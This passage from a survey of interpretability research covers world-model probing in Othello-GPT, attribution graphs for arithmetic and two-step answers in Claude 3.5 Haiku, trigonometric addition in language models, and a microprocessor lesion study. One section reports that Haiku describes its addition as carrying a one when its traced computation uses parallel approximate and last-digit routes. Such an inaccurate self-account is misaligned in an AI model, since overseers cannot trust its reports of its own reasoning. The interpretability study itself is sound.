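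The binary autoencoders of Quirke and Cho also use on/off codes, but they don't change the language model. The codes therefore describe the original network, though there is no guarantee that the network uses them. In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues also kept the network's weights fixed and trained only the codes, and performance was significantly worse. The original network evidently relied on information that the codes discard, and it learned to work without that information only through fine-tuning.

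## The board squares inside an Othello-playing network

Tamkin and colleagues could check their codes because their artificial language had known states. Othello also has known states, so it allows a similar check in a network that nobody has altered to use codes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves and tested whether it keeps track of the board. The board can be described by 64 variables, one per square, each with three possible values.

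### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it is not enough to know who owns it now.

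Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. It receives no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the top prediction of the random-game version was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

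### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. Even at the best layer, linear probes misread 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% they misread on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misread only 1.7%, while their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

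The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board rather than read it from the network's activations. The same kind of probe could not compute the board from an untrained network's random activations, which partly addresses this concern. But training might have produced features that the probe then used to compute the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code by changing the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

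| Probe | Labels | Error, 2022 study | Error, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

Two moves show why the labels matter so much. Suppose black opens at C5, trapping the white disc on D5, and white replies at C4, trapping the black disc on D4. Neither move affects the white disc on E4.

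| Square | After C5, white to move | After C4, black to move |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| D4 | black, yours | white, yours |

E4 keeps its colour but changes from mine to yours, while D4 changes colour and stays yours.

Suppose the network stores E4 as a number m, +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and the player to move as a number t, +1 for black and −1 for white. The disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 means black and −1 means white. For E4 this gives 1 × (−1) = −1 after the first move and (−1) × 1 = −1 after the second, so the disc is white both times.

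A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + c, and check whether it is positive, so it can't multiply m by t. For a black disc, (m, t) is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both sums must be positive, and they add up to 2c, so c must be positive. For a white disc, (m, t) is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both sums must be negative, and they also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative too, and no choice of weights works. A probe with two ReLU neurons can separate black discs from white ones, because ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) equals 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

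So a network could have one clean number per disc and still fail a linear probe for colour. A nonlinear probe would succeed, but only by doing a small calculation that the network may never do. Nanda and colleagues warn that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to a person looking at a board, but "mine" and "yours" are more convenient for predicting legal moves because the same rule then applies to both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so pick out one player's moves. This supports the relative labels without relying on a probe.

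The untrained-network control in the 2023 study is harder to interpret. It scored about 35%, worse than the roughly 53% that Li and colleagues calculated for calling every square empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a better comparison, a baseline that predicts the board without working out any flips. It used only whether a disc had been placed on a square, by which player and how long ago, and was right about 80% of the time under either set of labels. The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74%, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg notes that a baseline that roughly estimated flips would leave a smaller gap.

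### Editing a square

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board by changing one square of it. They took a partial game and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the nonlinear probe gave a different value for that square, then repeated this in each later layer. If the altered board has N legal moves, the network's N highest-ranked predictions should be exactly those moves. Each wrong or missing move counts as an error.

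Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a much simpler edit, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging, board reachable in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nudging, board unreachable in legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
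| Adding a direction to erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Unlike the probes, the edits show that later layers use the value of a square, and use it as the rules of Othello require. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, and the predictions change to match. The unreachable boards are especially good evidence, because no training game could have contained them. The simpler edit also largely answers the worry that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself, since adding a fixed vector can't do that.

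The edits had to cover several layers, however. Li and colleagues describe a case where the next layer restored the original value after an edit, and Nanda and colleagues found that editing too few layers had little effect. Later layers may still use information about the real game that the edit did not change.

The network probably also has ways to predict moves without using the board. From around move 30, the correct legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has simpler circuits for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Yet editing a square in the second half of the game still reduces the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may form an initial prediction in early layers and use the board to refine it in later ones.

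It is less clear how discrete the code is. The three values come from the probe, which picks the highest of three scores, and the activations along each direction are continuous. The network responds correctly when an edit changes a square's value, but it could do so without storing exactly three values.

### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT would need about as many layers as there are moves in a game to update the board after every move, as a programmer would. It has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it must work out many of the flips in parallel.

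Part of this computation is well understood. A square is empty until its token appears, and attention in the first layer copies information about which tokens have appeared to the current position. A probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before that step and 98.9% after it. The network also has a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction for one such disc makes the network predict moves as if that disc had not been flipped. This edit reduces errors from 1.69 to 0.49, but it is less reliable than the edits above.

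Working out who owns each disc is harder, and researchers have found narrow rules for this tied to particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network's values for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning the opponent's. This is reasonable because the opponent, who just played A4, may have captured the discs next to it. But if B4 and C4 are "mine" and D4 is empty, the move captures nothing along that line, and other neurons have to outweigh this one because it pushes all three squares the wrong way. On the "bag of heuristics" view, the network is a large collection of such partly reliable rules, whose effects add up.

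Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, at most four questions deep, that predicts the neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the latest flips. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons belong to the next stage, which computes legal moves from the board. For instance, one might respond when a certain diagonal makes a certain move legal.

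Singh and colleagues tested these rules by ablating the neurons for one pattern. If the rules are right, the network should give a move a lower probability when that pattern makes it legal, but not when a different pattern does. On average, the probability fell by 0.057 in the first case and 0.031 in the second, so the effect was only about twice as large as the control. The 5-to-10-fold difference reported in the paper's abstract refers to how often the probability collapsed almost completely, on squares away from the centre. Nearly all of the network's top predictions also remained legal after the ablation. The researchers take the incomplete effect as a sign that they are missing other mechanisms. They also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit the form of local rules.

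Garg measured a failure that seems to come from a shortcut. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the move list does not record passes. The network's top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall, but only 98.67% of the time after a pass. This may be because attention to every other move would assign discs to the wrong player once someone has moved twice in a row, but Garg did not test this explanation.

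The terms "bag of heuristics" and "algorithm" can overlap. If a programmer's loop over all squares and directions ran in parallel, it would also look like hundreds of local checks. The difference depends on whether the checks follow a common pattern and cover every case. The network has rules that misfire and need correction, which suggests that its checks don't, but researchers have not decoded enough of the network to be sure.

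### The same board by different routes

Whether the network has a "world model" of Othello depends partly on what counts as one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting legal next moves is too easy a test. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it doesn't keep track of the board.

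They propose two stricter tests, which use longer continuations and need no access to the network's activations. The compression test uses two move sequences that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both, so a network that accepts a continuation after one sequence but not the other has made an error. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different boards and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal on only one of the boards.

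The version trained on random games scored almost perfectly, with 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship version scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. Its compression score of 0.00 means that it almost never treated two routes to the same board alike. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts another finding from the same work: the championship version produces mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves is replaced with other legal ones.

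The championship games themselves may explain part of the low score on distinction. Experts avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games may learn to give a legal but poor move a low probability, which the tests can count as rejecting it. This is a weaker explanation for the compression score, because a good move is normally just as good however the players reached the board. The championship version also did worse on the older measures, with more illegal predictions and an error of at least 9.4% even for nonlinear probes. So the stricter tests do not overturn the findings about the random-game version, but they show that those findings depend on the training data.

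Later studies have mostly added evidence that networks encode the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reports up to 99% accuracy at matching their internal features to the board without supervision. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies provided. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on games with different rules, and linear probes could still read mine, yours and empty for each variant, though less accurately when one network had learned several. These results make it unlikely that the code is a quirk of one network. They do not address Vafa and colleagues' objection, because a network can encode the board well and still treat two move sequences that lead to the same board differently.

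Cao and colleagues studied how the random-game version of the network handles the rules. The total probability it gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, which is easy to miss if one checks only the top prediction. Linear probes on the activations could be used to identify whether a move was legal and which rule an illegal move broke. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses this information. The same question was open for the board code until researchers edited squares in it.

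The reason the code develops is also uncertain. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a "myopic" network, in which the computation at each move serves only to predict the next move. This network represented the board much less well, which suggests that the code develops partly because it helps with later predictions. But the myopic network was also harder to train and worse at the game, and the paper calls for more experiments.

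The network trained on random games therefore represents the board internally, and its predictions depend on that representation. Researchers cannot infer from the 64 values alone how the network computes them, because a program that updates the board after every move and a collection of overlapping local rules could both produce the same values and respond correctly to the same edits. Current knowledge of the procedure comes from studies of individual neurons and attention heads and is incomplete.

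## Intermediate steps in a language model's addition and two-step answers

Researchers can read and edit the board inside Othello-GPT, but they know much less about the steps that produce it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced such steps for a few short questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that the company released in October 2024. Their examples are some of the best evidence that internal features can reveal steps of reasoning, because the team used the features to predict what changing a step would do, and then changed it.

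### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to one output, with arrows showing how each feature influenced later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one, starting with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input at one layer and, unlike in an ordinary transcoder, contributes to the predicted feed-forward output of all later layers as well as its own. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

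Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers gives a substitute model whose parts are easier to label than neurons. It is a rough copy. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (These were prompts the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back as fixed quantities called error nodes. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors it uses to rescale activations. The corrected substitute reproduces the original's output exactly, but only for that prompt.

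With those parts fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. If one feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a later feature is 0.3, the arrow between them has a value of 0.6. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

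The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing a group of features in that model and checking whether the output and the other features respond as the graph predicts.

### 36 + 59

Haiku answers 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph contains several parallel routes to this answer, which fall into two kinds.

| Route | Features of the two numbers | Features that combine them | Result |
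|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | near 36; near 60 | near 36 plus near 60 | sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6; ends in 9 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. Neither route carries a one, and carrying is unnecessary as long as the approximate route's estimate is accurate enough to determine the correct tens digit.

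Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the third column lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model needs them. Suppose a single feature detected "the sum ends in 5" directly from the two last digits. Its input would be one amount that depends on the first digit plus another that depends on the second. If it switched on for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, both totals would have to be positive. But the totals for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 contain the same four amounts in different pairs, so at least one of them would be positive too, and the feature would switch on for a sum ending in 4 or 6. An intermediate step that recognises particular pairs of digits avoids this problem. (The same kind of argument shows why a linear probe can't read black and white from "mine" and "yours".)

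The interventions mostly fit the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit route weakened and the approximate route stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such numerology with caution. Suppressing the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still had the sum's approximate size but not its last digit.

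Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 active in text with no visible sum. The text was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the feature was active just before the model predicted the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature evidently has the same function here as in arithmetic prompts, which is hard to explain if its label describes only a pattern in those prompts.

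These findings resemble the "bag of heuristics" in Othello-GPT, but here the researchers could also see how the rules feed into one another. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "graph of heuristics".

### The model's explanation of its own sum

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but only the addition of 6 and 9 also appears in the graph. The researchers also traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before.

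They attribute this to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add by being trained to give accurate answers, so its description need not match its method. Language models showed a similar gap when Izawa and colleagues asked them about their own numerical precision.

The graph is incomplete, so some unidentified part of the model might carry a one. But the model's explanation omits the approximate route, and the interventions show that this route affects the answer.

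### Adding with sines and cosines

A network can add last digits by placing numbers on a circle and adding their angles. A property that seems discrete, such as "ends in 6", therefore doesn't require a discrete code with ten possible values.

A clock with twelve hours gives the simplest example. Let each number n stand at an angle of 30 × n degrees, stored as the two continuous values cos(30n) and sin(30n). The network can find the position of a sum without ever working out an angle, because of two identities:

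cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

To add 7 and 8, the network starts with the points (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees, the position of 3. This is correct because 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate by how closely its point lines up with (0, 1). The candidate 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. Adding scores from a second circle, on which each step is 150 degrees instead of 30, widens this small margin. The total is 2 for 3, 0 for 2 and 4, and 1 for the next-highest candidates, 1 and 5. Every quantity is continuous until the network makes the final choice, which produces a discrete answer.

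Small transformers trained on remainder arithmetic can learn a method of this kind, called the clock algorithm. The wave-like structure that Li found in networks with two-valued weights belongs to the same family. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock algorithm in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number fit a combination of a straight line that grows with the number and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, a shape they call a generalized helix.

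Adding 36 and 59 shows how the circles work. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. A slightly imprecise reading of the second circle would give only "about 95", but the first circle supplies the last digit. The two circles therefore serve much the same purposes as the two routes in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also see this resemblance, but note that some of Haiku's features, such as one for sums that start with 9, don't fit a periodic description.

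Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on GPT-J's activations to test whether it uses the helix, because a good fit alone does not show that it does. They ran the model on a sum, changed the first number, and copied in the activations for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 at the best layer. They then repeated the test with two approximations of those activations, one using the helix and the other using the same number of directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible.

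| Task | Real activations | Helix | General-purpose directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix preserves most of the information the model uses for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The lower scores on division, multiplication and the equation suggest that the model's representation of numbers has some structure the helix does not capture.

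Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two numbers' helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. The researchers found a helix for the sum in all three models and consider this compelling evidence that the models use the clock algorithm. It is good evidence that the models compute a periodic code for the sum, but weaker evidence about how they do so, because other procedures can produce the same code.

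### When a periodic pattern is not a usable code

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that six language models from three families represent numbers mainly with sine waves, including numbers in ordinary sentences. But periodic patterns are easy to find, and some mean little. Researchers often detect them with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves and shows a spike at each prominent period. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. They found the same spikes without any model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

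They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and used linear probes to predict each number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 for remainders after division by 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance even though its spike at period 10 was larger.

This can happen because a spike reflects only differences between averages, such as the average embedding of numbers ending in 3 and that of numbers ending in 4. If the individual numbers are scattered widely around those averages, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike at a given period is necessary but not sufficient for decoding the remainder linearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark's conclusion rests on more than spikes, since they also showed that GPT-J's answers follow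 the helix.

### The same sums by different procedures

Small networks that add perfectly with periodic codes can still use different procedures. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described an alternative to the clock algorithm, which they named the pizza algorithm. It starts by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates, as the clock algorithm does. On the twelve-hour circle, 7 and 8 add up to 3. The point halfway between them lies at 225 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90, the position of 3. 1 and 2 also add up to 3, but the point halfway between them lies at 45 degrees, directly opposite the first midpoint. Doubling 45 also gives 90, so the later steps have to treat opposite points alike.

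The method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, as 1 and 7 are, because their average is the centre, which has no angle. For such pairs, the network needs another circle with a different period. The score a pizza network gives the right answer therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which hardly matters in a clock network.

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on a scale where a high value means that distance hardly matters, and reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the same measure to networks trained with different learning rules, all of which score between 0.976 and 0.990, well inside the clock range. It also shows that a good fit can't establish which algorithm a network uses, because formulas for the clock algorithm explain 81% of the variance in artificial data generated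 by the pizza algorithm, and the reverse is also true.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the clock and pizza circuits can coexist in a single network, but argues that one abstract algorithm covers all such circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the pizza's representation is a flattened version of a more general doughnut-shaped one, and that the networks turn these shapes into scores in the same way. Whether the clock and the pizza count as two algorithms therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

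The training task can also affect how a model adds. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition. When the answer spanned several three-digit tokens, the models had to compute remainders and developed circular codes. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and the representations varied with the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

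The steps are easier to name in two-step factual questions than in arithmetic. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph from Lindsey and colleagues contains two routes to the answer "Austin". In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The second route consists of direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, which the researchers interpret as a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

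The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this result, because Dallas was still the only city in the prompt. The model must have used the state as a separate piece of information and looked up its capital.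 Similar swaps worked for other places, but those that were not U.S. states sometimes required stronger activation of the substituted features.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they describe these cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. The Dallas result therefore shows that Haiku can answer in two steps, but not how often it does.

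Even a successful graph leaves much unexplained. Haiku's transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, which appears in the graphs as error nodes that nobody can interpret. One request for malware was written partly in scrambled letters. Almost every node on the scrambled part was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The graph also doesn't explain how attention patterns form, because it holds them fixed. When Haiku picks option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph traces the choice to a feature that is active on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognised that option as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns.

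A more basic objection is that the substitute model may reach the same outputs by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Part of the agreement in their published interventions is automatic because the technique holds earlier layers at preset values. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switches to Sacramento and 98.

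Cross-layer transcoders may also be biased towards short explanations. A feature that can write to every later layer can supply the result of a second step directly, so the graph no longer needs a feature for the first. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose true steps are known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced circuits of several steps with sums of single steps, and training it to keep few features active, as is usual, encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. If Haiku's transcoder has this bias, it would be more likely to omit a real Texas step than to add a false one, and the direct arrows from Dallas to Austin would be less trustworthy than the path through Texas.

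The researchers' labels for features can also be wrong. When they checked every feature on all 10,000 two-digit addition problems, they found that many of the labels they had chosen from ordinary text were incorrect. For example, they had labeled the feature for 6 plus 9 as one that detects any sum ending in 5. No such complete check exists for most topics.

Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have since worked with Anthropic on replications and extensions of the method, published on Neuronpedia. Replication can show that the tools work for other researchers and on other models, but it would also reproduce a transcoder's bias.

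### Swapping words the model does not write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) avoid two of these problems by working directly with the original model's activations and reporting success rates over whole sets of prompts. This work, also from Anthropic, covers newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Jacobian lens finds a direction in the residual stream for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, it calculates how a small change in the activations would alter the model's scores for every possible output, both immediately and at later tokens, and averages this over a thousand texts. Moving the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word at some point. To read an activation, the lens scores it against all the directions and lists the words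 with the highest scores. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words in many contexts, even if it doesn't do so in the current one.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

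They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the unspoken middle step with a random alternative of the same kind. The top answer changed to match the new step in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The models therefore often use the middle step to compute the answer, although the swap did not produce the matching answer in the remaining trials.

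The "ant" direction might contain a little of the answer "6", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, bypassing the second step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model uses that step to find the answer.

They also tested whether these directions matter more than other representations of the same concept. They built a probe for each middle step from the average activations on prompts that implied it, then split the probe into a part made of the word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder redirected it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the change from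 spreading into the word directions. This result illustrates Lampinen and colleagues' warning that the most prominent pattern in a network need not be the most important.

The lens can also show several steps in order. Opus 4.5 answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing out the intermediate steps. The number 21 reaches the top of the lens's list first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end. Further interventions confirmed that each value matters at the depth where it tops the list.

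Removing the strongest word directions at every token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero. Most predictions of ordinary text changed far less. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps take over the role of the internal ones.

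The title compares these representations to the "global workspace" of a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who are not at Anthropic, discuss this comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The evidence about intermediate steps doesn't depend on the comparison.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. One test applied the same swap to many different questions, for example replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words worked poorly. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues consider is that the model's working code for small numbers doesn't line up with the directions for the number words, which one might expect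 if that code is periodic.

Models also use information that never passes through these directions. After a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made the model identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, however, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width and broke them in about the right place, although numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required the model to report the line's length or calculate with it. A word on the list can therefore indicate a step that the model uses, but a missing word does not show that the model isn't using that information.

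## Systems whose computation is already known

Nobody has a complete account of how Claude or GPT-2 works, so researchers can't check what their methods miss in these models. A probe or an attribution graph may give a plausible explanation of a language model and still leave out most of the computation. One remedy is to test the methods on a system people already understand, either because engineers designed it or because its task has only one correct answer for every input.

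### A processor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies analyses that neuroscientists commonly use on brains to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors from microscope images, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and recorded every transistor.

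A transistor in this simulation is either on or off, so its state is binary without the kind of threshold Balogh chose for GPT-2. Engineers also know what these binary states do. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending the contents of two registers (small stores of one byte each) to a circuit that adds them. That circuit is built from one-bit adders, the adders from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this hierarchy.

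### Transistors that only one game needs

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording point out that the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, and that none is specialised for a game. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program that the chip reads from memory. It would therefore be wrong to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", even though the evidence comes from an intervention on a system without noise.

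A general-purpose transistor can look specific to one game. Suppose it is part of a subtraction circuit, and only Donkey Kong subtracts before its first frame. Breaking the transistor would then stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games. If the test had lasted longer or included a fourth game, the transistor might have belonged in a different row of the table.

The results also depend on the kind of lesion. Forcing a transistor on has no effect if it is already on whenever the game uses it, so some of the 1,565 apparently dispensable transistors may be essential. A transistor stuck on can also send a false signal to circuits that would have worked without it. Setting a neuron to zero carries similar risks.

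The outcome was also very coarse, because a game's failure to start does not show what the broken part did. The edits to Othello-GPT were more informative because the researchers predicted which moves each edit would make legal, and the network's output could have differed from those predictions in many ways. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

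### Real signals that explain little

Recording without intervening did not help much either. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting that brightness. They think the pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in a neuron might call the neuron a brightness detector. Balogh's labels for GPT-2's neurons rest on the same kind of evidence, the inputs on which each neuron is most active.

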